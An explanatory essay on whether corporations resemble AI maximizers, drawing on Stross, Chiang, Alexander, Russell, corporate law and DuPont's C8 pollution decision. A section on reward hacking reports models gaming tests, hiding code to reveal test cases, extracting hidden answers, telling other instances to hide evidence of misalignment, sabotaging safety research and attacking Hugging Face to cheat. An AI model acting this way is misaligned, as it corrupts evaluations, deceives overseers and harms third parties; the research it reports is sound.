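Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the body that is supposed to regulate it. Ajit Pai, the head of the American telecoms regulator in 2017, had once been a lawyer for Verizon, a large internet provider. He had just voted to abolish net neutrality, the rule that providers must treat all internet traffic alike. In Stross's account, an agency that regulates complicated technology has to hire people who understand it, and most of them come from the industry, so capture can happen without a conspiracy. Once in office, they often help their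 former colleagues by raising barriers against new competitors or removing safeguards that protect the public. Pai's career is weak evidence by itself, since he may have opposed the rule on principle, but the hiring problem will arise in any specialized field.

Delay can make a sound law useless. The European Union's rule that websites must warn visitors about cookies, the small files that sites use to track them, would have been a good idea in 1993 or 1996, Stross says, but it appeared in 2011, when sites had plenty of other ways to track people. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, had remarked in 1995 that the web went through five years' worth of change every twelve months. By that yardstick Stross calls the law nearly a century late. (Fifteen to eighteen years, multiplied by five, comes to between 75 and 90.)

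His other example was Uber. The European Court of Justice ruled in December 2017 that Uber was a taxi service and not just a web app. By then the company was eight years old and had spread around the world, subsidizing its drivers to put competitors out of business. A delay that long can cost taxi drivers their livelihoods, though the law did eventually restrain Uber. Stross expected the law to do worse against true AIs, which would change too fast for it, and he said he had no solution.

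### Whether revenue is the end or a means

Stross makes several statements about companies' goals that can't all be true of the same company in the same sense. In one paragraph of the talk, he calls revenue both the hidden paperclip goal of every company and an instrumental goal, as vital to a company as breathing is to a mammal. Later, summing up this part of the talk, he says that paperclip maximizers already exist, but that unlike the "naive vision" of one, existing AIs have several agendas: their overt goal, profit, expansion into new areas and the wishes of whoever is in charge.

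If revenue is the final goal, Tesla is not a battery maximizer. It makes batteries because they sell, and it would switch to umbrellas if umbrellas sold better. On this reading, companies closely resemble Bostrom's machine, because no amount of revenue would be enough. But Stross's claim that companies seek revenue because of instrumental convergence would no longer make sense, since convergence requires agents with different final goals and here they would all have the same one. The goal would also have to be profit rather than revenue, since companies regularly turn down sales that would lose them money.

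If revenue is a means, the comparison with breathing fits better, but it suggests that a company need not maximize revenue. Mammals breathe only as much as they need to. A family brewery that wants to make good beer for one town needs enough money to cover its costs and get through a bad year, but has little use for more. A company that wants to make as many batteries as possible can use any amount. A company's overt goal, which Stross treats as a front, therefore determines how much money it will pursue and how much damage it will do along the way.

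This reading is also awkward for him, because if brewers, insurers and car makers all seek money and friendly laws despite their different purposes, they look like a real-life case of instrumental convergence, one of the main reasons people give for fearing a machine like the one Musk describes. The case is imperfect, though, because Stross attributes the pattern to selection, in which companies that don't make money disappear. Selection would produce the same pattern among companies that reasoned badly or not at all, whereas Bostrom's claim is about agents clever enough to work out what would help them. Selection also requires only that a company make enough to survive, although fierce competition can raise that amount.

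If companies have several agendas, they don't meet Stross's definition of a paperclip maximizer, which has a single priority, but they could still be harmful. An agent that gave weight only to revenue, growth and its chief executive's wishes would level the town next to its factory whenever doing so scored slightly better on those three goals. The town would be safer if one of the agendas included its welfare, or if the agendas conflicted, as when a chief executive would rather have a quiet life than another factory.

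The reading that allows for several agendas fits the talk best. It accounts for Weinstein and Krugman's bankers, who make little sense if every company simply maximizes revenue. But under this reading, Stross has to give up his boldest claim, that paperclip maximizers already exist, for the less startling one that powerful organizations give outsiders little weight unless someone makes them.

### From slow AI to fast software

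According to a comment under the published text, Stross was halfway through writing the talk when he came across Chiang's essay, and the resemblance is due to "convergent paths". Boing Boing credited both men with the view that business leaders project fears of their own businesses onto computers. Chiang argued this, but in the talk Stross says only that Musk's alarm about AI is "curiously mirror-blind". Stross is more interested in what software will do to society next than in why rich men fear AI, and he treats the history of companies as the best available evidence.

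Equitable Growth, an American economics think tank, understood him this way, describing the business corporation as his template for thinking about non-human intelligence. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2018) summarized the talk as "don't worry about AI". This omits the second half, where Stross describes several new applications of AI and says they will warp societies even worse than slow AI did.

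Stross dismisses the singularity, the supposed moment when AI improves itself beyond human control, as a religious story with "and then a miracle happens" at several points in the plot. He expected tools that optimize themselves in ways people can't follow, but that are no more like a human mind than a Boeing 737 is like a seagull. The comparison is less reassuring than he seems to intend, because a 737 flies much faster and further than a seagull. A tool could likewise outdo a human mind without resembling one.

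Stross links companies to software through advertising. He calls the decision to pay for the public web through advertising, which he dates to 1995, a terrible mistake. He counts the advertising industry among his old, slow AIs and says it tries to maximize its hold on people's attention. Each person has only 168 hours in a week, so the industry has to learn more about everyone to make better use of those hours. Software then selects whatever keeps people looking, and threats and horrors do this very well. If someone reacts more strongly to a public hanging than to a couple kissing, the software shows the hanging. This outcome follows from paying for attention and measuring it, even if no engineer wants it.

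Stross gave four examples of what would come next:

- propaganda that uses social media data to find each voter's sore points
- fake video that almost anyone could make
- apps that use machine learning to become as addictive as possible, perhaps by watching the user's face through the phone's camera
- a game that combines people's locations with their religion, politics or sexuality, and eventually rewards its players for mob violence

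Stross's prediction that fake video would arrive in less than a decade has held up well, and tools for making it are now common. His propaganda example relied on Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The first commenter on the published talk asked whether the firm was a sham that campaigns had largely ignored, and someone replied that it hardly mattered because the real thing would arrive soon.

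The mob game is the least convincing example, although Stross ends the talk with it. He says the developer would be neither a hostile state nor an extremist group, just "a paperclip maximizer doing what it does". One reader objected that no company wants its users to attack people, so the developers would have to be Nazis already. Another suggested arms makers and prison owners as candidates. In Stross's story, the game trains its players for months and then turns violent at a time fixed in advance. Such a plan needs someone who intends the violence, whereas outrage can be a by-product of selling advertisements.

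Corporate history is therefore a fairly good guide to how companies will use software, because many of the same companies own it and they still seek revenue. It is less useful for predicting what software might do if it came to have goals that no company had chosen. Stross's point about delay applies most widely, because it depends only on a technology changing faster than the law and not on any likeness between companies and machines.

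### The 2019 talk and a later remark

Stross returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a talk at the University of Edinburgh's *IT Futures* conference, where he asked whether a company has a mind. No single engineer could design a Boeing 787, which has about six million parts, but Boeing and its suppliers have a process for designing, building and maintaining it. Stross compares this to the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it well by following a rulebook. He concludes that Boeing has no mind as such but works as "an ad-hoc rules-based AI system", with drives like those of a living thing: it grows, takes in revenue as food, and becomes more efficient when machines replace its fragile human parts.

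This is more careful than the 2017 talk, in which he asked what "our AI overlords" want. It also answers the objection that companies don't think, because his argument no longer depends on their thinking. The Chinese Room is an imperfect comparison, however, because nobody in Searle's room understands Chinese, whereas Boeing employs thousands of engineers who each understand part of the aeroplane. Automating the engineers' work would make a company more like Searle's room and Kuipers's corporation without people.

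In *Artificial Intelligence* Stross again rejected the singularity, which he called "the rapture of the nerds". He said the real threat was opaque systems that take in a society's unspoken prejudices and turn them into decisions nobody can appeal, or "computer says no". In 2017 he had made the related complaint that people can punch someone who abuses them but can't punch a corporation. An applicant refused a loan by software similarly has nobody to argue with. Here the company and the machine are alike because the people they harm can't hold them to account, which could be true even if neither was maximizing anything.

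The programmer Simon Willison quotes a November 2023 remark in which Stross blames individuals. Stross said that technology billionaires had read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map", and that they were rich enough to bend reality to fit their desires. This reverses the direction of influence in Chiang's essay, where the billionaires' conduct shapes the stories they tell about AI. The remark is also hard to reconcile with Stross's picture of the corporation as a hive. In 2010 he had described chief executives as people whom corporations co-opt, and in 2017 as parts that a company can replace. If a founder can spend billions of dollars building something he misread in a novel, many of his company's goals are his own, much as Krugman had argued.

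## The reply that the likeness is no argument against AI risk

Stross used the history of companies to predict what software would do. Chiang treated the resemblance between companies and imagined machines as a reason to doubt people who fear such machines. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Slate Star Codex, answered Chiang in January 2018. He accepted the resemblance but thought it had no bearing on whether dangerous AI would ever exist.

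### Fusion plants and stars

Alexander expects corporations and future superintelligences to have some things in common because both are non-human optimization processes. For example, both can know what people value without acting on it. He says Facebook "knows" that people enjoy meaningful relationships offline, because it consists entirely of people who know this, but it has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He expects a superintelligence to be in a similar position.

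Alexander objects to how Chiang uses the comparison. People often borrow metaphors from science, such as calling the Pentagon's budget a black hole. Astronomers were unsure for a long time whether black holes existed, but nobody tried to settle the question by citing the Pentagon's budget. Alexander thinks Chiang's reasoning is worse than that, because corporations and AI do work in similar ways. He compares it to hearing that engineers may one day build fusion power plants, noticing that these would resemble stars, declaring that stars are the real fusion plants, and concluding that we will never have fusion power.

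If anything, stars count in favour of fusion power, since they prove that fusion releases energy. Likewise, if corporations pursue a goal with no regard for the people they harm, then a powerful system with a goal can behave that way, which is only part of what Bostrom claims about machines. Stars don't show that anyone can build a working fusion power plant, because a star's own gravity holds its fuel together and engineers can't copy that. Similarly, callous companies don't show that anyone can build a machine far more capable than people, or that such a machine would escape control.

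### Projection and where the worry came from

Alexander also objects to the diagnosis of projection. In his practice, he is very reluctant to make it unless he knows the patient well. He describes a patient who says she thinks her husband hates their children. An amateur therapist decides that she unconsciously hates them herself and finds it more comfortable to attribute the feeling to him. The therapist is then shocked to learn that the husband is abusing the children.

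Alexander argues that anyone who looks for resemblances will find a plausible story, and he makes up a few to show this. In one, Einstein imagined stars that suck in everything around them because superstar physicists like him helped science departments take money from the arts and humanities. In another, the atomic scientists believed in chain reactions because they lived through a series of events that led from a laboratory discovery to the destruction of two Japanese cities. These stories fit about as well as Chiang's does, even though black holes and chain reactions are both real.

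Still, the origin of a belief sometimes matters. Suppose someone has never read any of the arguments about AI and worries only because Musk does. If Musk would be alarmed whatever the facts were, his alarm is not evidence, and Chiang has given this person a good reason to stop relying on it. But someone who worries because of Bostrom's reasoning about instrumental goals can check that reasoning regardless of who thought of it.

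Another of Alexander's comparisons has the same difficulty. Hollywood celebrities speak out about global warming, and when he was writing, the public was learning how badly some people in Hollywood had behaved. Nobody would conclude that the celebrities were projecting their moral failings onto carbon dioxide. Alexander says that conclusion seems sillier than Chiang's argument only because we are already convinced that global warming is real. But that is a big difference. Climate scientists had long records of measurements, but in 2018 the case for fearing superintelligence was mostly an argument about machines nobody had built. People who couldn't judge that argument therefore had more reason to ask who was making it.

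Alexander says Chiang gets this wrong as well. The theory came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has also listed ways corporations differ from a superintelligence. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed the worry before Silicon Valley's tycoons did.

The worry that machines will take control is about twenty years older than the name "Silicon Valley". In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) quotes a lecture that the mathematician Alan Turing gave in Manchester in 1951. Turing thought that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

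Alexander is less convincing when he says that leading AI scientists brought the theory to public notice. Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* (2019) that in 2010 many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but they were "mostly outsiders" to the field. Russell himself was convinced by 2013. So for some years most of the early worriers were not AI researchers, though they were not technology billionaires either.

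### Whether Chiang was arguing about AI at all

Some Slate Star Codex readers thought Alexander had missed the point. One, komponisto, wrote that Chiang's argument was really about capitalism, which Chiang considered dangerous for the same kinds of reasons that billionaires consider AI dangerous. The comparison would count against AI risk only if capitalism were harmless, and Chiang believes the opposite. Another reader, danielsodash, called the essay neutral about AI, or perhaps complacent, and suggested that everyone worry about both AI and capitalism.

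They were right about Chiang's main purpose, since he ends by asking companies to behave better. Alexander also overstates his case when he says Chiang uses the analogy to prove that fears of AI are absurd. Chiang assumes the strawberry scenario is absurd and uses the analogy to explain why technologists believe it.

But Chiang takes a position on AI. He offers his diagnosis of technologists as an alternative to the view that their warnings reflect a real threat. He also writes that "we don't need to worry about Google's DeepMind research division", then a leading AI laboratory. Evidence about capitalism could not support that claim about AI. Without such remarks, komponisto's defence would succeed, and Chiang's case against corporations would be just as strong.

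Alexander says little about these claims. When a reader, Sniffnoy, pointed this out, Alexander replied that he would answer "if Chiang gets around to making an object level argument", meaning one about AI itself, and linked to his FAQ on superintelligence. Another reader complained that he kept recasting Chiang's argument as a silly one and then refuting that. The complaint is a little unfair to the fusion example, which exposes a real gap in Chiang's reasoning. But a bad argument can have a true conclusion, so Alexander's post gives readers who doubt the danger of AI little reason to change their minds.

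Sniffnoy then identified an argument about AI in the essay, that superintelligence is so poorly defined that people could just as well imagine it as harmless. A reader called petealexharris replied that if superintelligence could equally well take any of a billion forms, only a lack of imagination would make anyone think most of them were safe. Another, Peter, pointed out that a harmless theorem-proving machine would not prevent someone else's machine from taking over the world. He wrote that most steppe nomads were probably no danger to someone living in eleventh-century China, but one dangerous nomad was enough. Both replies show that a vague definition is a poor reason to feel safe, though neither shows that a dangerous machine is likely.

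### Knowing what people want and being moved by it

Chiang's most important claim about AI is that a superintelligent machine "ought to realize" that covering the planet in strawberry fields is in nobody's interest. A superintelligence could surely realize this in the sense of predicting that people would hate it. But Chiang's argument works only if the machine would then stop, and the orthogonality thesis implies that it could understand people's wishes perfectly without sharing them.

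Sniffnoy compares this to the way people regard evolution. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants. Biologists know this, and many use contraception anyway, without feeling that they are making a mistake. A machine could similarly know what its makers meant to ask for and treat it as just another fact about them.

Appealing to the machine's own interests doesn't help, because these depend on what it wants. If it wants only strawberries, covering the planet with them is in its interest. It could even pass a version of Chiang's test for insight by stepping back, noticing that it had been flattening cities to make room for fields, and asking whether this was a good idea. It would then estimate how many strawberries each course of action would produce, and continue flattening cities because that would produce more.

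Russell explains that AI researchers have generally called a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. He traces this to Aristotle, who wrote that we deliberate about means and not ends. On this view, a highly competent machine could cause a catastrophe simply because people can't fully specify what they want, even if it never becomes conscious and invents its own goals. Chiang could object that a mind incapable of questioning its goals isn't really intelligent, but Musk's strawberry picker is dangerous because it is competent, whether or not we call it intelligent.

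Chiang could make a better case by drawing on moral philosophy. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must feel at least some reluctance to do it. If they are right, a machine that came to believe destroying civilization was wrong would have some motive not to do it. But the machine could know that people consider something wrong without agreeing, as an anthropologist can learn a society's taboos without adopting them. Even if it agreed, its reluctance might be slight and not outweigh a much stronger desire for strawberries.

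### Models that exploit their scoring rules

Chiang and his critics could only speculate about this in 2018, but researchers can now study models that understand instructions fairly well. Developers train these models partly by scoring what they do and reinforcing whatever scores highly. The score stands in for what the developers want. For example, a model learning to program might score points when its code passes tests. If it finds a way to pass the tests without solving the problem, it is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way its developers didn't intend.

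Rogero (2026) wrote *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review of the evidence, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which has long warned about AI. The review includes a 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gave a model the same task with different instructions and recorded how often it reward hacked.

| What METR added to the prompt | Rate of reward hacking |
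|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| An explanation that the work would help researchers to combat Alzheimer's disease, and a request not to take shortcuts | 70% |

The differences between these figures could be due to chance if METR ran each version only a few times. But none of the instructions brought the rate below 70%, even though they told the model fairly plainly what the user wanted.

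The model might not have understood that its solutions counted as cheating. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning offers some evidence. Rogero reports that models sometimes mention an instruction in their reasoning and then break it. An OpenAI model in training wrote that it "could fudge by making analyze worthless and always verifying as true", meaning that it could write a check that approved everything.

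Other evidence is less clear. The researcher Kunvar Thaman found that the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of cases of reward hacking on his benchmark. He takes this to suggest that models often present an exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. A model that does this is more like the executives in Chiang's essay, who replace their own judgment of what is good with the market's. It is not a clear case of knowing what people want and ignoring it.

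An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, addresses this problem more directly. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model on statements about what users, developers and the program grading it preferred, then tested it on cases where the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users and developers. The model strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training continued. Ignorance of what people wanted is a less likely explanation for this result, because the researchers had given the model that information.

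In June 2026, METR reported that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had cheated so much that its abilities were hard to measure. METR (2026) gave the model software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would face. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same set-up.

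The time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. Counting them as failures gave about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do.

A model can cheat in METR's sense without knowing that anyone would object, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often it happens. There is better evidence of such knowledge in incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, which included attempts to instruct another instance of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. A model would have little reason to hide something that it expected people to approve of. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported these incidents, and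 said it might worry more if future models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.)

If intelligence brought insight, as Chiang supposes, more capable models should cheat less. The studies Rogero reviews had mixed results. Cursor, which makes programming tools, found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The same was true on a benchmark called ImpossibleBench, except for Anthropic's Claude models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less.

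A model's understanding of what people want can still affect how it behaves. Anthropic found that models trained in ways that led them to reward hack also became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage safety research. It had some success preventing these effects by telling the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable, so they were no longer learning to disobey. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, but it suggests that a model can learn something worse from cheating when it believes cheating is forbidden.

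These results count against the idea that a system will do what people want as soon as it understands what they want. They are much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would destroy civilization for the sake of strawberries. The models cheated after training that rewarded high scores, and nobody has shown that they pursue scores in everything they do. A model that cheats on a programming test might refuse to hurt anyone. But in July 2026, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

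### Russell's fossil fuel industry

Russell fears superintelligent AI and also compares it to corporations. In a *Financial Times* column reprinted in the NZ Herald, he told the journalist John Thornhill to "think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system". He said people gave this system the fixed objective of maximizing its profit, and "it has won". He described the industry as a machine whose parts are people, and thought it won because it was "a sort of a superintelligent entity".

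Russell considers the industry an example of the mistake he fears people will make with AI, which is giving a capable system an objective that leaves out something they care about, such as the environment. The system then pursues that objective at the expense of whatever they left out. The example therefore supports his warnings about AI, whereas Chiang used a similar comparison to dismiss such warnings.

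He exaggerates, though. Nobody gave the whole industry a single objective, and it has lasted partly because billions of people want cheap fuel, not only because it outwitted people. It also falls well short of Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence, but the example doesn't depend on that. If an industry no cleverer than its critics can do so much damage in pursuit of a badly chosen objective, we have reason to be careful about what objective we give to something cleverer.

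The column also compares the remedies. Economists want to make companies pay for the environmental damage they cause, for example through a carbon tax. Russell wants to build AI systems that are uncertain about what people want and check with them regularly, instead of pursuing a fixed objective. Governments can introduce a carbon tax after decades of pollution, but Russell warns that a capable machine with a fixed objective might act in advance to ensure it achieves that objective, so people might lose control before they could correct the mistake.

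## Do firms maximize profit?

Russell's comparison assumes that oil companies maximize profit. Doctorow assumed much the same about all companies, arguing that the law requires managers to put investors first unless the misery this causes would end up reducing the quarterly return. If he is right, the law gives a corporation its final goal, and a manager would have to break the law to follow their conscience at investors' expense.

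### What the law requires of directors

The best-known authority for this view is a lawsuit against Henry Ford by two of his shareholders, John and Horace Dodge. In 1916 the Ford Motor Company had nearly $54 million in cash and bonds and could expect to make more than $60 million in the coming year. Ford wanted to build a bigger plant and a smelter, pay no special dividends for the time being, and charge $360 for a car that would have sold for $440. The lower price meant giving up at least $48 million on 600,000 cars. He said his ambition was to employ still more men and help them build up their lives and homes. The Dodges, who were by then making their own cars, sued for a dividend.

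In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the Supreme Court of Michigan held that a business corporation is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Directors can choose how to pursue that end, but they can't replace it with another. Justice Ostrander, who wrote the opinion, saw an obvious difference between building a hospital for the company's workers and a general plan to benefit mankind at the shareholders' expense. The court upheld an order for Ford to pay about $19 million in dividends.

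But the judges refused to block the expansion, saying that they were not business experts and that companies often have to plan far ahead. They also left wages, hours and prices to the directors. They calculated that Ford could spend about $24 million on his plans and still have nearly $30 million left. So he lost the money he had no clear business use for, but he could still sell cars for less than people would pay.

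The leading modern case, *eBay v. Newmark*, came before the courts in 2010 in Delaware, where most of the largest American companies have long had their legal home. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a website that ran most of its classified ads for free, and eBay owned a minority of the shares. After eBay began competing with craigslist, Newmark and Buckmaster adopted a "poison pill", which makes it prohibitively expensive for anyone to build up a large block of shares. In practice it stopped eBay from selling its whole stake to a single buyer. They said they wanted to protect craigslist's culture of public service from whoever might buy their shares after they died.

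The judge, William Chandler, concluded that Newmark and Buckmaster had really wanted to punish eBay, and he cancelled the poison pill. He also rejected their defence in principle, ruling that directors of a for-profit company with outside shareholders could not use such a device to protect a policy that openly sought not to maximize the company's value. He didn't order craigslist to start charging for its advertisements, and he accepted that the two men could keep the site as it was for as long as they held a majority. If they had been the only shareholders affected, he said, nobody could have objected.

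Most business decisions never face that much scrutiny. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder can rebut this by showing, for example, that most of the directors who approved a decision had a personal interest in it. Otherwise the court will accept any decision that has a rational business purpose. Chandler's examples include gifts to charity and higher pay for employees. A board that raises wages by 10% can say it expects fewer people to quit, and it doesn't have to show that 10% will bring in more profit than 5% would.

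In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court stated that modern corporate law does not require companies "to pursue profit at the expense of everything else", and that many of them don't. One of the majority's examples is a company that spends more on pollution control than the law requires. But the justices said the owners must agree, and each company in the case belonged to a single family. The case was about whether religious employers had to provide insurance for contraception, and corporate law is mostly state law, so Chandler's ruling still stands. By 2014, more than half the states also let founders create a "benefit corporation", which aims at a public benefit as well as profit. Some AI companies have since chosen this form.

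Directors of an ordinary American company therefore have to inform themselves, keep their own interests out of the decision, and be able to connect it, however loosely, with the shareholders' benefit. They can get into trouble if they announce that they have stopped pursuing that benefit, as Newmark and Buckmaster did. They don't have to pick the most profitable option or give special weight to the quarterly return that Doctorow mentions. The law rarely prevents a manager from treating workers decently.

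Investors can still press managers for profit without going to court. They can vote out a board, sell to someone who will replace it, or tie managers' pay to the share price.

### Managers with aims of their own

Milton Friedman wrote his 1970 essay to complain that executives were not maximizing profit, though people often cite it as a description of how companies behave. He objected that a manager who spends company money on a social cause is spending other people's money and in effect taxing them without a vote. He also conceded that a large employer in a small town may gain in the long run by improving the town, and may find it convenient to call this social responsibility. An outsider therefore can't tell from a company's generosity whether it has given up any profit.

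The economist Herbert Simon doubted that managers could maximize profit even if they wanted to, because nobody in a firm can list everything it might do and work out the profit from each. In the 1950s he argued that people instead look for an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. A car maker might aim for a 10% return and a fifth of the market. If it falls short, its managers search until they find an option that meets both targets. If they meet the targets easily, they tend to raise them. The company may keep improving this way for decades without comparing all its options.

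Simon's manager differs from a maximizer with a modest goal. Bostrom's agent, whose goal is to make 32 paperclips, keeps checking them because each check makes success slightly more likely, whereas the manager would count them once or twice and stop.

Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) deals with managers who can calculate perfectly well but want something other than profit. A founder who owns all of her company might want a corporate jet that costs $10 million more than it will save. She bears the whole loss, so she buys the jet only if she values it at $10 million or more. Suppose she sells 90% of the shares and stays on as manager. The jet now costs her $1 million and the other shareholders $9 million. If flying in it is worth $2 million to her, she will buy it, and the company will be worth $10 million less.

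Investors can anticipate this and will pay less for the shares, so the founder has a reason to accept audits or limits on her spending. Jensen and Meckling define the agency cost as the sum of what the owners spend on monitoring the manager, what she spends on reassuring them, and whatever loss remains. Some loss nearly always remains, because at some point further monitoring would cost more than it saves. A company can therefore make less profit than it would if one person owned it all, even when everyone involved acts rationally.

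The agency problem can make a company treat outsiders better or worse. A manager who wants a quiet life may not bother to fight a new safety rule. Another, whose bonus depends on this year's earnings, may skip repairs that the shareholders would have wanted.

Yudkowsky raises a more abstract objection in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He argues that corporations don't meet the conditions of the coherence theorems, which are mathematical results about consistent choice. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. She will pay a penny to swap juice for coffee, another to swap coffee for tea, and a third to swap tea for juice, ending up with the drink she started with and three pennies fewer. Roughly, the theorems show that an agent who never makes this kind of mistake must choose as if it were maximizing the expected value of something, which for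 the paperclip maximizer is the number of paperclips.

A company can fail the test even when everyone in it passes. Imagine three directors who rank a new factory, a dividend and a takeover as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Factory | Dividend | Takeover |
| Director B | Dividend | Takeover | Factory |
| Director C | Takeover | Factory | Dividend |

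A majority of directors prefers the factory to the dividend, a majority prefers the dividend to the takeover, and a majority prefers the takeover to the factory. Each director ranks the three options consistently, but the board as a whole does not, so its decision may depend on which pair it votes on first.

Yudkowsky's own examples are about people within a company having different interests. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of being prosecuted personally. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who took the greatest risks would not get all of the benefit, so they have little reason to do it. He also observes that someone can often see a better strategy for a company than the one it follows. For example, very few companies have set up internal markets in which employees bet on the success of projects, although he thinks these would improve forecasts. He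 suspects the results would embarrass overconfident managers.

He grants that humans don't meet the conditions either, and some have done enormous harm. The board in the table can't settle on a factory, a dividend or a takeover, but all three directors might always vote against paying for a chimney filter.

### DuPont's decision of 1984

The chemical company DuPont faced a very similar decision, and lawsuits have since made thousands of its internal documents public. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses them to work out whether the company made the most profitable choice. DuPont used a chemical called PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. Between 1951 and 2013 it released C8 into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. By the end of the 1970s its scientists knew that C8 was toxic, didn't break down and accumulated in the body.

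In 1981 DuPont learned of a study in which rats exposed to C8 had fetuses with eye and nostril defects. It then monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with the chemical while pregnant, and two were born with eye and nostril defects. The company moved women out of the C8 unit but didn't tell the authorities or the neighbours. In 1984 its employees quietly collected tap water from the surrounding area and found C8 in it.

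Executives met that May to decide whether to stop using C8, keep using it and install equipment to limit the pollution, or keep using it without the equipment. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping, but the executives worried about losing a very profitable business. They kept using C8 without the equipment, and the company later more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales analyse this choice with the standard economic theory of deterrence. Let C be the cost of preventing the pollution, L the penalty if the company is caught, p the probability of being caught, and D the harm to everyone else. A company that cares only about profit will pay for prevention only if the expected penalty, pL, is greater than C. Prevention is worthwhile for society whenever D is greater than C. The two come apart when

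pL < C < D.

Their estimates for DuPont, in 1984 dollars, are:

| | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| C | $19 million | An incinerator to destroy the waste |
| L | $100 million | Legal penalties and settlements up to 2017 |
| D | $369 million | Illness and death among 70,000 people living nearby |

The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales discount the running costs at 5.6% a year after inflation, because a company can invest the money until it has to spend it. If the incinerator ran forever, the running costs would come to $1 million ÷ 0.056, or about $18 million. Adding the building cost gives roughly their total. By the same arithmetic, an incinerator that ran only until DuPont stopped using C8 in 2013 would have cost about $15 million.

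DuPont eventually paid about $1.1 billion. The largest part was a $670 million settlement in 2017 with about 3,500 people who had fallen ill. But at the 1984 interest rate of 9.8%, a dollar due in 2017 was worth less than five cents in 1984, so that settlement would have counted for only about $31 million at the meeting.

The estimate of harm is deliberately low. It counts only six diseases, only in the six water districts closest to the plant, and leaves out environmental damage. One of the diseases is kidney cancer, with about 21 extra cases expected in those districts for each year of exposure.

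With these figures, the incinerator would have paid for itself only if DuPont had at least a 19% chance of being caught (19 ÷ 100). Suppose the executives put the chance at 10%. The expected penalty was then $10 million, so going without the incinerator saved the company $9 million on average and cost its neighbours at least $369 million. With the cheaper incinerator, the break-even chance falls to about 15%, so going without it would still have saved the company money on average.

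Shapira and Zingales think the executives would have put the chance below 19%. In 1991 the American environmental regulator offered chemical companies a limited amnesty for reporting risks late. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined, so companies had evidently been withholding a great deal. DuPont was also unlucky. A farming family whose cattle were dying happened to hire Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, and he noticed a single passing mention of the chemical among tens of thousands of documents. Later, emails in which a DuPont lawyer had written candidly about C8 turned up on the company's servers. The argument from bad luck is weaker than the amnesty figures, because almost any discovery looks improbable if someone lists all the steps that led to it, and another lawyer might have found other evidence in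 the documents.

A profit maximizer could have made DuPont's choice, but the case doesn't show that DuPont was one. Nobody has found a document in which the executives did this calculation. In an earlier version of the study, Shapira and Zingales (2017) wrote that the documents suggested a rational decision. In the 2026 version, they say there is no clear evidence that senior people consciously decided to harm anyone. The memo on the 1984 meeting omitted key facts about C8 and recorded a consensus that long exposure to low levels of it was not a health hazard. People who prefer not to know about a harm may behave much like people who have calculated that ignoring it is profitable.

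Self-interested managers would have made the same choice. By the time the news came out, the executives of the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press, so they had little to lose. If everyone had been certain that the company would be caught decades later, the shareholders would have wanted the incinerator, since $19 million is much less than $100 million, but the managers could still have preferred to go without it. Shapira and Zingales assume that the board wanted to maximize shareholder value, noting that executives held about 1.5 million share options. The assumption is reasonable, but the documents can't confirm it.

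It is also a single case, so it can't show how often companies do such a thing. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it had an excellent reputation and seemed unlikely to do it, which makes the case more striking. They cite a 2022 survey of leading financial economists, in which 47% denied that profit maximization creates significant negative externalities and 30% said it does.

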